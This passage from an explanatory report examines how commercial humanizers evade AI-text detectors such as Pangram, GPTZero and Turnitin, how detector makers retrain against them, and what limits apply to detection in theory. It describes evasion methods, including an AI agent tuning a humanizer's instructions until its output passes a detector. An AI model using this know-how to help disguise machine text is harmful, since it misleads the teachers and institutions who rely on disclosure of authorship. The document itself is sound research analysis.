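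Commercial humanizers' rewrites that beat one detector sometimes beat others and sometimes don't. StealthGPT got more than half of its rewrites past GPTZero in 2025 but very few past Pangram. WriteHuman's rewrites averaged a "human" score of 0.96 across seven detectors in October 2026. Since no score can exceed 1, each detector's average must have been at least about 0.7. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) also reports that rewriting tuned on one detector can carry over to others.

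### Agreement after humanizing

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram and GPTZero scored the same abstracts before and after Undetectable AI rewrote them. For the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the Spearman correlation between the two detectors' scores fell from 0.74 to 0.19. Cohen's kappa, which compares their yes-or-no verdicts, fell from 0.54 to 0.22. Kappa measures how much more often two detectors agree than chance would produce:

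κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The results were similar for the abstracts from 2013 to 2015, where the correlation fell from 0.72 to 0.10 and kappa fell from 0.50 to 0.20.

The counts behind these figures suggest that using both detectors on humanized text would not help, because the two don't make up for each other's misses, though the figures alone might suggest that they do. The published flag rates and kappas for the recent abstracts imply roughly the following verdicts on 1,344 texts (336 originals and three AI versions of each).

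| Verdict | Before humanizing | After humanizing |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the text | 630 | 11 |
| Only Pangram flags it | 292 | 34 |
| Only GPTZero flags it | 21 | 33 |
| Neither flags it | 401 | 1,266 |
| Same verdict from both | 77% | 95% |

The detectors gave the same verdict more often after humanizing because both passed nearly every text. Two detectors that each flagged about 3% of the texts at random would agree on about 94% of them, so an observed agreement of 95% gives a low kappa.

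The rank correlation probably fell for a similar reason. Before humanizing, the sample mixed originals that mostly scored low with AI versions that mostly scored high, and both detectors ranked them in broadly the same order. After humanizing, most of Pangram's scores were close to zero, so its ranking depended on tiny differences.

Of the 1,299 humanized texts that passed Pangram, GPTZero flagged 33, or under 3%. Using both detectors would have raised the number of flagged texts from 45 with Pangram alone to 78, and some of those were humanized versions of the published originals. Both detectors flagged 11 of the texts, compared with the one or two expected by chance, so a text caught by one was more likely to be caught by the other. Another humanizer could produce less overlap.

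High agreement between detectors is not evidence of accuracy either. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 105 web articles, without humanizing them, and the two gave the same label to 82%. Agreement was higher, at 95%, on the humanized abstracts, where both detectors missed almost all the AI text. Of the 19 web articles they disagreed on, GPTZero labelled 10 as AI and Pangram labelled the other nine, so their total counts of AI articles differed by only one.

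### A matched test on federal prose

Pangram and GPTZero are both trained detectors, but Wang and colleagues compared a wider range of methods on 92 passages of US federal agency prose. Each passage had a human original, an AI-styled rewrite and four humanized versions, one from each file of the open humanizer. Because all versions of a passage covered the same content, a detector couldn't tell them apart by subject.

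Fifty-four of the passages came from an existing data set, along with rewrites by the older models GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat. The other 38 came from 2026 news items, speeches and press releases by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Federal Reserve, and two 2026 models rewrote them.

Wang and colleagues tested five detectors. One was Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each possible answer to a question. They asked it whether a human or an AI had produced the text, and used the probability it gave for AI as the score. The other four were Fast-DetectGPT, Binoculars, the trained detector RADAR, and a classifier that OpenAI had released with GPT-2. The table compares each detector's results on the AI-styled drafts and the humanized versions.

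| Detector | AUROC, drafts | AUROC, humanized | TPR at 5% FPR, drafts | TPR at 5% FPR, humanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 | 73% | 57% |
| RADAR | 0.72 | 0.65 | 4% | 5% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.57 | 0.69 | 8% | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0.54 | 0.65 | 5% | 8% |
| GPT-2 classifier | 0.44 | 0.66 | 4% | 20% |

Humanizing made the text harder for Jev to distinguish from human writing but easier for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars. A rewrite that works against one detector can make the text easier for another to detect. However, the three detectors that improved had started near or below chance, so there was little room for the humanizer to make them worse.

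The starting scores were probably low partly because a model had made the drafts by rewriting human text rather than writing something new. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested this difference with 1,800 human texts. For each text, four language models each wrote a new text to match it, rewrote the human text, and rewrote their own text. The table gives the share that three detectors caught at a 1% false positive rate.

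| Detector | New AI text | AI text rewritten by the same AI | Human text rewritten by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 94% | 83% | 15% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91% | 78% | 31% |
| RADAR | 67% | 65% | 12% |

RADAR learned from examples and the other two detectors measure predictability, but all three did badly on human text that an AI had rewritten. A university that used all three would still detect such text poorly. Perrone and Romano caution that the models changed the human texts more than they changed their own, so whether a human or an AI wrote the original may not explain the whole difference.

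For their *Triospect* benchmark, Bao and colleagues had human editors, commercial tools and language models humanize new AI text, which is easy to detect. Humanizing lowered Binoculars' AUROC from 0.92 to 0.63, Fast-DetectGPT's from 0.91 to 0.63 and RADAR's from 0.84 to 0.73. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT ended close to their scores on the humanized federal passages, where they had started much lower. Whether humanizing seems to help or hurt these two detectors may depend mostly on how well they detected the text beforehand.

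Raidar, a detector in the same benchmark, has a language model rewrite a text and measures how much the text changes, since models tend to edit AI text less than human text. Its AUROC held up much better, falling only from 0.93 to 0.91. But at a 1% false positive rate, the share of AI text it caught fell from 77% to 41%, so it would still have lost much of its practical value.

Paraphrasing can also make ordinary AI text easier to detect. In *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a small model lightly paraphrased ChatGPT answers, and no detector's AUROC fell on either of two data sets. The paper attributes this to patterns the small model added. The open humanizer may have left similar traces in the federal passages, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

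Jev gave WriteHuman's rewrites from the October leaderboard an average AI probability of 0.86, although the seven commercial detectors had scored them as almost certainly human. The rewrites may not have fooled Jev, but the leaderboard has no human texts to show how often Jev would wrongly flag human writing. On the federal passages, Jev classified 24% of the human originals as AI at a threshold of 0.5.

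Jev's advantage may also be limited to federal prose. In a 30-text pilot using leaderboard texts, its AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.80 for Binoculars and 0.84 for Fast-DetectGPT. The human passages in the pilot were a different kind of text from the leaderboard texts, which may have made the task easier for some detectors.

### What does a score below chance mean?

On the 38 passages from 2026, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT had below-chance AUROCs of 0.37 and 0.39 before any humanizing. Given a random human original and a random AI rewrite, Binoculars would rate the human text as more likely to be AI-written 63% of the time. Both 95% confidence intervals are below 0.5 (0.28 to 0.47 for Binoculars and 0.29 to 0.47 for Fast-DetectGPT), so chance in the selection of passages is unlikely to explain the scores.

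Reversing Binoculars' scores would raise its AUROC on these passages to 0.63. But Perrone and Romano measured an AUROC of 0.98 on new AI text, which the same reversal would lower to 0.02. A teacher who doesn't know how a text was produced can't know whether to reverse the score.

Wang and colleagues don't know why the scores fell below chance. They removed the line breaks to check whether layout was the cause, but the AUROCs fell further, to 0.31 and 0.30. Length could be a factor, because the AI texts were longer than the originals. The 2026 originals may also contain some AI-assisted writing, which would make their "human" label partly wrong. The researchers consider this least likely for the Federal Reserve speeches.

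The rewrites were also written in an unusual, stereotyped AI style that few people would request, with abstract wording and stock connectives such as "Additionally". The test covered only one genre and one humanizer, and it included no current commercial detector, so it doesn't show how Pangram or GPTZero would perform. Wang and colleagues also set the thresholds for the 5% false positive rate on the same human texts they used for testing, so they base their main conclusions on AUROC.

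### How much does a second detector add?

Suppose a university flags any text that either Jev or Fast-DetectGPT flags. In the federal test, they caught 57% and 20% of the humanized passages, each at a 5% false positive rate. If each detector's result on a text were independent of the other's, the combined rates would be:

- Share of humanized text caught = 1 − (0.43 × 0.80) ≈ 66%
- False positive rate = 1 − (0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 9.8%

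In a group of 1,000 human texts and 100 humanized ones, adding Fast-DetectGPT would correctly flag about nine more humanized texts and wrongly flag 48 more human ones. Flagging only texts that both detectors flag would lower the false positive rate to 0.25% but catch only about 11% of the humanized text.

The university could probably do as well by lowering Jev's threshold instead of adding a second detector. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev caught 80% of the humanized passages with a 24% false positive rate. A standard smooth curve fitted to this result, the 57% result and Jev's AUROC gives a detection rate of about 66% at a 9.8% false positive rate. On these figures, the second detector adds almost nothing, even if the two are independent.

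*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors make independent errors by running Binoculars and an open version of Pangram on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when AI text was rare. The two detectors wrongly flagged 5,278 of the same pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent, so independence was a good assumption for human text.

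On AI text, the two detectors tended to catch and miss the same items. The correlation between their flags was 0.27 on a large English benchmark and 0.18 on essays and scientific texts that people had written with AI. Two detectors from the same maker overlapped more. On the English benchmark, the commercial Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that the open Pangram model missed, but only 4% of those the open model caught.

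With a correlation of 0.27 on AI text, the university's combined detection rate would fall from 66% to about 60%, only three percentage points above Jev alone. But the false positive rate would stay near 10%, because the errors on human text would still be independent. The 0.27 comes from different detectors and from text that nobody had humanized, so it is only a rough guide to this pair.

Detectors built in different ways may still share weaknesses. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked general-purpose models whether AI had written a text and compared their answers with Pangram's. On 1,000 recent news articles, the leading models agreed with Pangram 4.1 on 93% to 98%. When asked to explain their verdicts, several models largely cited the same evidence. Two accurate detectors will agree on most texts anyway, so their agreement doesn't establish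 that they share weaknesses. But if they rely on the same features of the wording, a humanizer that removes those features could beat both. The news test didn't include humanized text, and one co-author works at Pangram.

A poorly chosen second detector can also do more harm than the calculation suggests. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested several detectors on the same human-written academic texts from 2018 to 2022 and found false positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. If a university flags a text whenever any of its detectors does, its false positive rate is at least as high as that of its worst detector.

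Combining detectors' scores before setting a threshold can work better. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) combined a trained detector with one that measures predictability and one that measures writing style. The combination was more accurate than its parts, with the largest gain on paraphrased text. It wrongly flagged fewer human scientific papers than the trained detector did alone, but still flagged 58 of the 1,000 tested (5.8%).

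## How do detector makers respond, and what happens next?

Adding a second detector catches little more humanized text and wrongly flags more human writers, so detector makers mostly try to improve the detector they already have. They collect humanized text, train on it and release an update. Masrour and colleagues give the most detailed public account of this method. They built a detector called DAMAGE at Pangram and published both its gains and drawbacks.

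### Training a detector on humanized text

Masrour and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter network on human documents from before 2022 and on AI counterparts to them. One version, the baseline, saw no humanized text. For the other version, they added humanized text in five steps:

1. They took educational web pages as a stand-in for student essays and had language models write an AI counterpart to each page.
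2. They bought basic one-month subscriptions to humanizers and ran both the human pages and the AI counterparts through them, up to each plan's word limit.
3. They cut the results into chunks of about 300 words and gave each chunk its original label. A human text kept the label "human" even after a humanizer had rewritten it.
4. They repeated the humanized chunks 18 times, because these made up only 0.68% of the training data.
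5. After training, they mined human text for false positives and trained again, as Pangram had done with its earlier detector.

The third step keeps the network from treating a humanizer's own traces, such as odd synonyms, as signs of AI writing, even though a machine produced the final wording of every humanized chunk. If only AI texts had gone through the humanizers, the network could have learned to rely on these traces, and the next tool might leave different ones. The traces don't help predict the label when human and AI texts both carry them, so the network has to find signs of AI writing that survive the rewriting.

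Turnitin treats rewriting as extra evidence against the writer, whereas DAMAGE is trained to ignore it. When Turnitin launched its AI paraphrasing detection in July 2024, its chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, said that paraphrasing AI text with AI is probably a sign that the writer wants to hide the use of AI. The difference matters to students who humanize essays they wrote themselves because they fear a false accusation.

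Collecting the data was cheap, since subscriptions to all 19 tools in the Pangram audit, at $10 to $15 each, would cost less than $300 a month.

### The price in false positives

Masrour and colleagues tested the detector on student essays, using the humanizers that wrote best. The table compares the baseline and the final model with three variants that each change one step of the training.

| Training data | Humanized AI text caught, default threshold | FPR, default threshold | Humanized AI text caught at 5% FPR |
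|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no humanized text | 73.1% | 0.27% | 95.7% |
| Final model | 97.5% | 3.4% | 98.3% |
| All tools instead of the best ones | 98.9% | 6.0% | 98.9% |
| Only AI texts humanized | 95.6% | 3.2% | 96.8% |
| Whole documents instead of chunks | 95.6% | 3.1% | 96.7% |

At the default threshold, the final model caught far more humanized text than the baseline, but its false positive rate was more than 12 times as high. Among 1,000 human essays and 100 humanized AI essays, the baseline would correctly flag 73 of the AI essays and wrongly flag about 3 of the human ones. The final model would correctly flag 97 and wrongly flag 34, so about a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

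The new model falsely flags more human writing whether or not anyone uses a humanizer. Both models caught every AI essay that had not been humanized, so if the 100 AI essays had come straight from a chatbot, the new model would have caught no more of them and still added about 31 false flags.

Much of the gain also came from where the scores fell relative to the threshold. With both thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate, the baseline caught 95.7% of humanized essays and the final model 98.3%. The baseline already scored most humanized essays above most human ones, but often not high enough to reach its default threshold. Pangram could have caught many more of them without new training by lowering the threshold and accepting more false flags. At the 5% rate, the training still cut misses from 43 to 17 per thousand.

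Masrour and colleagues left bad humanizers out of the training data because training on every tool raised the false positive rate to 6%. But at a 5% false positive rate, the model trained on every tool caught slightly more humanized text than the final model, so a higher threshold for flagging text might have fixed the problem without leaving any out.

The evidence for keeping the original labels is also thin. When the researchers humanized only AI texts, detection fell by about two percentage points and the false positive rate hardly changed. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,500 human essays. At that size, the two models would have wrongly flagged about 48 and 52 essays, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results also include no human essays that had gone through a humanizer, the texts the labels should protect most.

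Pangram shipped a detector trained on humanized text in January 2025. Masrour (2025) reports in *Pangram can now detect AI humanizers* that it caught 93.7% of humanized text. That is lower than the research model's 97.5%, perhaps because the company wanted fewer false positives, but the announcement gives no false positive rate.

By Pangram's own count, later versions have a much lower false positive rate. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) reports false positives on 0.02% of nearly 63,000 English academic texts and 0.49% of poems. The rate for academic writing that had gone through Google Translate was 0.17%, but that is one false positive in 600 texts.

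Pangram (2026) promises never to release a model that catches more AI text overall by misclassifying more human writing. If a company keeps to that rule and can't separate humanized text from human text, it has to accept more misses. The results for Pangram 3.2 in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* fit that pattern. The detector flagged none of the older human abstracts and missed over 96% of the humanized AI ones.

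### One attack by the defender

Masrour and colleagues trained a humanizer against their own detector. At the default threshold, the detector still caught 93.2% of 2,000 AI essays, missing about 136. At a lower threshold, set to allow a 5% false positive rate, it caught all of them, because none of their scores were as low as those of most human essays.

This is good evidence that the detector can withstand one simple attempt, but weak evidence that it can withstand repeated ones. The researchers had 136 new examples of rewrites that worked, but didn't train on them. Their humanizer had also learned from the same kinds of tools as the detector, so its output may have been unusually similar to the detector's training data.

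The market also has many attackers, and customers will tend to find the one that succeeds. Suppose 20 sellers each have an independent 10% chance of beating a detector. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A test against only one of them would have a 90% chance of finding the detector secure.

### Several rounds of attack and retraining

*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) simulated a longer contest with scientific abstracts. In each round, an AI agent revised a humanizer's instructions until the humanizer's output consistently passed the latest detector. The defenders then trained a new detector on the AI text from all earlier rounds, and the agent attacked that one.

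After three rounds, the retrained detector caught 49.2% of the newest humanized text. Training on earlier attacks meant the agent needed more attempts to beat the later detectors, but it still succeeded each time. Ren and colleagues contrast this with the DAMAGE result, in which training on some humanizers protected against others.

The detector in these rounds was a small network that judged single sentences, so its miss rate is weak evidence of how a 12-billion-parameter model that reads several hundred words would perform. But the researchers also attacked Pangram's commercial detector on whole abstracts. It caught 96% of ordinary AI abstracts and 27% of those from a humanizer tuned against it. The published accuracy figures imply that it flagged no human abstracts in either test.

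The agent tuned its instructions only for scientific abstracts, and Epoch AI found that detectors do poorly on scientific prose when a model imitates a particular writer, so a humanizer for every kind of text might be harder to build. Ren and colleagues checked that the rewrites generally kept the content of the originals, so garbled text alone doesn't explain why detectors missed them.

### Moves and countermoves since 2023

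The commercial contest has already lasted much longer than three rounds. Turnitin released its first AI detector on 4 April 2023, according to Chapman University's *Turnitin to release AI writing detection capabilities on April 4, 2023* (2023). Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025) lists later products, including paraphrasing detection in July 2024 and a controlled writing environment called Clarity in May 2025. On 27 August 2025, Turnitin (2025) announced that its detector could also recognize text from "AI bypassers".

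Five days later, a customer on the software marketplace AppSumo asked the makers of Humanize AI whether the tool could beat Turnitin. They replied that it currently could not. They had already announced a new version for that Tuesday, because many detectors had updated their models after the release of GPT-5.

On 13 October, another customer asked the same question. Humanize AI had released its update and was testing it against four common detectors, but did not yet have results for Turnitin. The next day, according to its release notes, Turnitin updated its model again to catch more AI text, which made any earlier result the seller had against Turnitin out of date. The seller's slow progress also suggests that restricting access to a detector can delay an attack.

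GPTZero describes a more continuous process. According to Thomas, the company simulates attacks on its own detector, based on its tests of real paraphrasing tools, and trains on the results. It also has a separate label for AI text paraphrased with AI. Thomas shows two humanizers that advertised success against GPTZero, one claiming a 100% success rate, along with rewrites of theirs that GPTZero flagged. GPTZero chose these examples itself, but they show that a seller's displayed score can be false.

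The table puts the main dated events together.

| Date | Detector makers | Humanizer sellers and AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| April to December 2023 | Turnitin releases its detector and updates it against paraphrasing tools | Undetectable AI launches and reaches version 3 |
| July 2024 | Turnitin launches AI paraphrasing detection | |
| January 2025 | Pangram ships a detector trained on humanized text | |
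| August 2025 | Turnitin adds bypasser detection | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| September and October 2025 | Turnitin updates its model to catch more AI text | Humanize AI updates its tool |
| February and March 2026 | Turnitin changes its model again, and Pangram releases version 3.2 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4 |
| May 2026 | Pangram releases version 3.3 and two corrections within five days | |
| Summer 2026 | | Undetectable AI reaches version 11 |
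| By November 2026 | Pangram reaches version 4.1 | |

These dates show when companies released something, not whether it worked. For example, Turnitin's release note for October 2025 mentions better detection and a low false positive rate but gives no figure for either.

Pangram has published more numbers than its rivals, and others have often tested its detectors. By September 2026 it had released version 4, which it says catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers (The Decoder, *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake per 24,000 documents*). The next table compares that claim with earlier results for the company's detectors.

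| Pangram version | Tested by | Humanized text | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025, before the update | Pangram | Best-tier tools | 73% |
| January 2025, after the update | Pangram | Best-tier tools | 94% |
| August 2025 | Pangram | 20 tools | 98% on average |
| 3.2 (February 2026) | Pangram | Commercial tools | At most about 50% |
| 3.2 (February 2026) | University of Notre Dame | Abstracts, Undetectable AI 11 | Under 4% |
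| 3, exact release not given | GPTZero | 12 or more tools | 50% |
| 4 (by September 2026) | Pangram | 13 tools | 99% |

The 50% figure is inferred from Pangram's statement in May 2026 that version 3.3 caught twice as many commercially humanized texts as version 3.2. No detector can catch more than all of them, so version 3.2 caught at most about half. That agrees with GPTZero's test, though GPTZero is a competitor of Pangram.

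Pangram's own figures for detecting humanized text went from 98% in August 2025 to 50% or less for a version released six months later, then back to 99%. Some of the drop may come from a harder test set, since Pangram doesn't say it used the same tools throughout. New humanizers probably account for some of it too.

Pangram revealed the low figure only when it announced a replacement. *Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026) described an "incremental, but noticeable" improvement in the share of AI text the new version caught. Eleven weeks later, when Pangram announced the successor to 3.2, it said that text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human. A maker's launch figures are therefore not a reliable guide to how well a customer's current detector works.

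### Why neither side settles it

A detector maker can subscribe to a humanizer and train on its output, and a humanizer seller can submit that output to the detector and change whatever gets flagged. Ren and colleagues argue that this favours the seller because the detector maker has to move first. A released detector stays fixed until its next update, and the seller can start testing against it the same day. To respond, the detector maker has to notice a new evasion method, collect examples and retrain.

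A seller also learns more from each query than Pangram does. The seller knows that AI wrote the text it submitted, so a "human" verdict means the rewrite worked. Pangram doesn't know who wrote the texts its customers submit, so it can't tell whether its verdicts were right.

Detector makers have some advantages. A humanizer with many customers is easy to find and sample, which can make it a target. A university can also run a submitted essay through a newer detector later, when the student can no longer change it. But each new check is another chance to wrongly flag a human writer. If five detector versions each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, together they would flag nearly 5% of human essays at least once.

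Detector makers can also make attacks more expensive. According to The Decoder, automated use of Pangram 4 costs developers five cents per 100 words, two to ten times as much as before. At that price, testing 10,000 rewrites of 300 words each would cost $1,500. This might deter a student with a homemade tool, but it is unlikely to deter a company with thousands of subscribers, and honest customers pay the higher price too.

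*DACTYL* (2025), which introduces a collection of AI texts for testing detectors, compares the contest to detecting automated social media accounts. Researchers have been trying to detect such accounts since about 2010, while the accounts have kept changing to avoid them. The study concludes that nobody should expect a fixed detector to keep working, and that a useful goal is a detector that lasts for a considerable time. By that standard, a detector can be worth buying even if someone will eventually beat it, as long as updates arrive quickly enough.

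The AI models that write the original text also keep changing, and a detector can fail on a new one even if nobody is trying to evade it. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram classified only 34% of the abstracts it wrote as AI-written or AI-assisted. At about the same time, Pangram reported catching 99.5% of text from that model. The researchers don't know why the results differ, but suggest that the length of the texts or their unusual prompt may be the reason. Pangram did much better on the abstracts following its May update, more than two months after the model's release.

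In a controlled version of this test, the researchers trained small detectors on text from one model and tried them on text from another. A detector trained on text from Meta's Llama 3.3 caught 55% of the text from an open OpenAI model. When the training and test texts came from the same model, detectors nearly always caught at least 89%.

### How results go stale

The study of abstracts that reported 96% miss rates appeared at a conference that began on 31 August 2026. It tested Pangram 3.2, which the company had replaced in May. Pangram planned to withdraw all of version 3 on 30 September, so readers had about a month to repeat the experiment on even a related version. Epoch AI kept the detector versions constant in its own test because makers can update detectors without notice.

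The model card for Pangram 3.3 warns against trusting an outside benchmark as a current measure once it is public, because detector makers can train on it. The warning also applies to Pangram's own perfect scores on two older benchmarks listed on the same page.

Thresholds can also become outdated. When Wang and colleagues tried the threshold published with Binoculars on their development texts, it flagged almost none of the AI writing, so they had to set a new one. Pangram 3.3 rescaled its scores so that 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 separate its four classes. A university with a rule based on scores from version 3.2 would need to check whether its cutoff still means the same thing.

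According to The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy*, the free version of Pangram 3.0 labels lightly assisted text as human and moderately assisted text as AI-generated, so free and paying users can see different verdicts on the same essay.

Detector updates can arrive while a student is partway through an assignment. The University of Bristol's *Turnitin AI writing reports update* (2025) warned staff that a draft submitted before an update and a final version submitted after it might receive different scores. A higher score on the final version could mean that the student used AI after submitting the draft, or that Turnitin changed its model.

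*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* tested Pangram and found that changing the text around a sentence could also change the sentence's category. Pangram 4.1 classified a 2024 article as 93% human, although the article attributed many of its passages to ChatGPT. Much of the article was human writing, so the overall figure isn't necessarily wrong, but Pangram confidently labelled some segments containing ChatGPT passages as human.

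Human writing changes more slowly, but its changes may be harder to follow. Detector makers can always generate more AI text, but since 2022 they can't assume that new text from the internet is human. To measure the effect of training only on older human writing, Ren and colleagues pretended that chatbots had arrived in 2010. They trained a detector on human sentences from that year and tested it on sentences from later abstracts, all written before ChatGPT. Its false positive rate rose from about 14% in 2010 to 27% in 2020.

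Single sentences are hard to classify, which helps explain why even the first rate is so high. Pangram, which trains on far more data, seems to have avoided the problem so far. Its estimate of recent AI use in abstracts was close to that of the researchers' most drift-resistant method, while their ordinary detectors found a rise more than three times as large. As human text from before 2022 gets older, though, companies may have to pay people to write new examples and make sure they don't use AI.

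### Detectors that adapt without labels

Ren and colleagues propose a detector that updates itself on the texts it has to judge. A single essay from a new humanizer may look human, but a hundred essays from the same tool may share habits that are rare in human writing. The detector starts with a set of texts known to be human and a batch of unlabelled submissions. It then looks for a classification rule that

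- labels as few of the submissions as possible "human",
- while still labelling every known human text "human".

The second condition protects human submissions because they should resemble the known human texts. In the final round of the simulated contest, this detector caught 99% of the humanized text, compared with 49.2% for the one trained only on earlier rounds. When the researchers withheld a fresh batch from this detector, the humanizer could beat it too.

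The published accuracies imply that both detectors wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences, so the adaptive detector's better detection didn't come with more false positives. That rate would be far too high for accusing students, though the adaptive detector's errors on whole essays might be much rarer.

The method also assumes that human submissions look like the known human texts. If a teacher set an unusual assignment, the whole class might share habits that the older essays lack, and the detector could mistake those habits for signs of a humanizer. To use the method, a company would also have to rebuild its service to train on the texts customers submit.

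Bao and colleagues' Triospect takes a different approach that does not require training a neural network on humanized text. It assumes that humanizers change a text's style but mostly preserve its content. A language model produces a plain summary of each text's content and a second version that keeps the style but hides or replaces the ideas. An existing detector such as Fast-DetectGPT scores the original and both new versions, and a simple statistical model combines the three scores.

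Triospect raised the AUROC on humanized text by 22.3% over a strong existing method. Its statistical model still needs some labelled examples to learn the typical scores for human and AI text. A humanizer tuned against Triospect would be a harder test, since its developer could try to change an essay's outline as well as its wording.

### From the text to the writing process

Some detector makers now also collect evidence about how someone wrote a text. Turnitin's Clarity has students write inside a controlled environment. Pangram's Writing Playback shows whether someone typed the text in a Google document or pasted in a large part of it, and Grammarly's Authorship is similar. These records don't depend on the wording of the finished essay, so a humanizer alone can't change them.

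Detector makers had moved to a new proxy for authorship, the record of how a document was typed. Sellers responded with autotypers, which imitate a writing session, so the new proxy came under optimization pressure too. A typing record shows how the words got into a document, which is only indirect evidence of who composed them. Jenny Maxwell, the head of education at Grammarly's parent company, describes where this leads as "Bigger cat, bigger mouse" (Constantin, 2026, *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point*).

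Writing-process tools seem to have no published miss rates comparable to those for text detectors, so it is unclear how often autotypers evade them. It is also unclear how often the tools cast suspicion on honest students, such as those who draft in another program and paste the result.

Besides the drafting history, the Notre Dame researchers recommend considering any AI use the student disclosed and the student's explanation of the work. An autotyper doesn't help a student answer a teacher's questions about why the argument changed between drafts. Teachers need time to talk with each flagged student, so these conversations become harder to offer as the detector flags more people.

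## Is there a limit to what any detector can do?

Retraining a detector helps only while humanized text still differs from human text in some way that a classifier could learn. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) argues that the size of this difference limits how accurate any possible detector can be, so detection must become less reliable as AI text becomes more like human text.

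### The ceiling on detection

They measure the difference by total variation distance (TV):

TV = ½ × Σ |P(text, if AI writes it) − P(text, if a person writes it)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. TV is 0 if people and the AI produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text that the AI produces could ever come from a person. In this example with invented figures, a detector can see only which of three styles a text is in.

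| Style | Share of human texts | Share of AI texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Formal | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Ornate | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, and the TV is half of that, or 0.2. One of the best rules available is to flag the ornate texts, which catches 40% of the AI texts and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones, a gap equal to the TV. In general, no detector's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than the TV, however much training data it has.

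AUROC is the average TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, so this limit also gives a ceiling on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

Schnell (2026) adds in *Who Wrote This?* that a detector's average error on equal numbers of human and AI texts is at least (1 − TV)/2. The table shows these limits for three values of TV.

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Lowest possible average error |
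|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% | 5% |

Even the best detector may not reach the AUROC ceiling. In the three-style example it gets 0.63, not 0.68.

The theorem doesn't imply that AI text will approach human text. Sadasivan and colleagues offer some evidence, from simulated data and estimates on real text, that more advanced models can have a smaller TV. They also note that someone could train a model to imitate a particular group of people. But a model can write as well as a person and still write differently. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that nearly all detectors flag assistant-trained models more often than the raw models they came from, which is further evidence that detection partly depends on the style this training produces.

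### The reply: collect more text

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but consider it too pessimistic for many practical cases. Someone who wants to know whether a social media account is a bot can look at hundreds of its posts, and small differences add up. They show that the number of samples a detector needs grows in proportion to

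(1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − target AUROC)),

where TV is the distance for a single sample. As long as TV is above zero, some number of samples is enough.

Suppose an AI model has a habit that appears in 55% of its sentences and 45% of human ones. For a single sentence, the TV is 0.1 and a detector that looks for the habit has an AUROC of 0.55. If the detector counts the habit over 100 sentences, its AUROC rises to about 0.92, and over 400 sentences to more than 0.99. If the difference in frequency were half as large, the detector would need 400 sentences to reach 0.92.

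Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on real text. A simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 with two samples from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by roughly 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect. These figures are for text from older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.5.

Schnell explains that the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues describe what happens as the two kinds of text become more similar, while Chakraborty and colleagues describe how much evidence a detector needs to tell them apart when some difference remains.

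The main version of the reply assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. Real sentences aren't independent. A student who has written one formal sentence will probably write another, so the second adds less evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a version for text made of separate topics, where sentences on the same topic depend on one another. The detector then needs more text, but a finite amount is still enough.

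Differences between human writers are harder to overcome. Suppose 5% of people share all the AI's writing habits, and a detector can perfectly recognize everyone else's writing as human. More text from one of the 5% only confirms that this person writes like the AI. If the detector flags all text with those habits, its FPR is 5%. To get down to 1%, it has to let 80% of such text pass, so it catches only 20% of the AI text, however long the texts are.

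Combining samples can also mislead. If a student writes nine essays and has AI write the tenth, a detector that judges all ten together may miss the AI-written one.

### Has the market reached the limit?

Nobody can measure TV directly for real prose, but a detector's results give a minimum for it, because the gap between the detector's TPR and FPR can't exceed the TV. The retrained detector that Masrour and colleagues built caught 97.5% of humanized essays with an FPR of 3.4%. Apart from sampling error, the TV for those essays and humanizers must have been at least 0.94, so the humanizers were far from producing text that no detector could recognize.

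A detector's failure is much weaker evidence of a limit, because a better detector might succeed on the same text. Jev did so in the federal test by Wang and colleagues.

Also, to evade a detector, a humanizer only needs to produce text that the current detector misses, and this text may be unlike anything a person would write.

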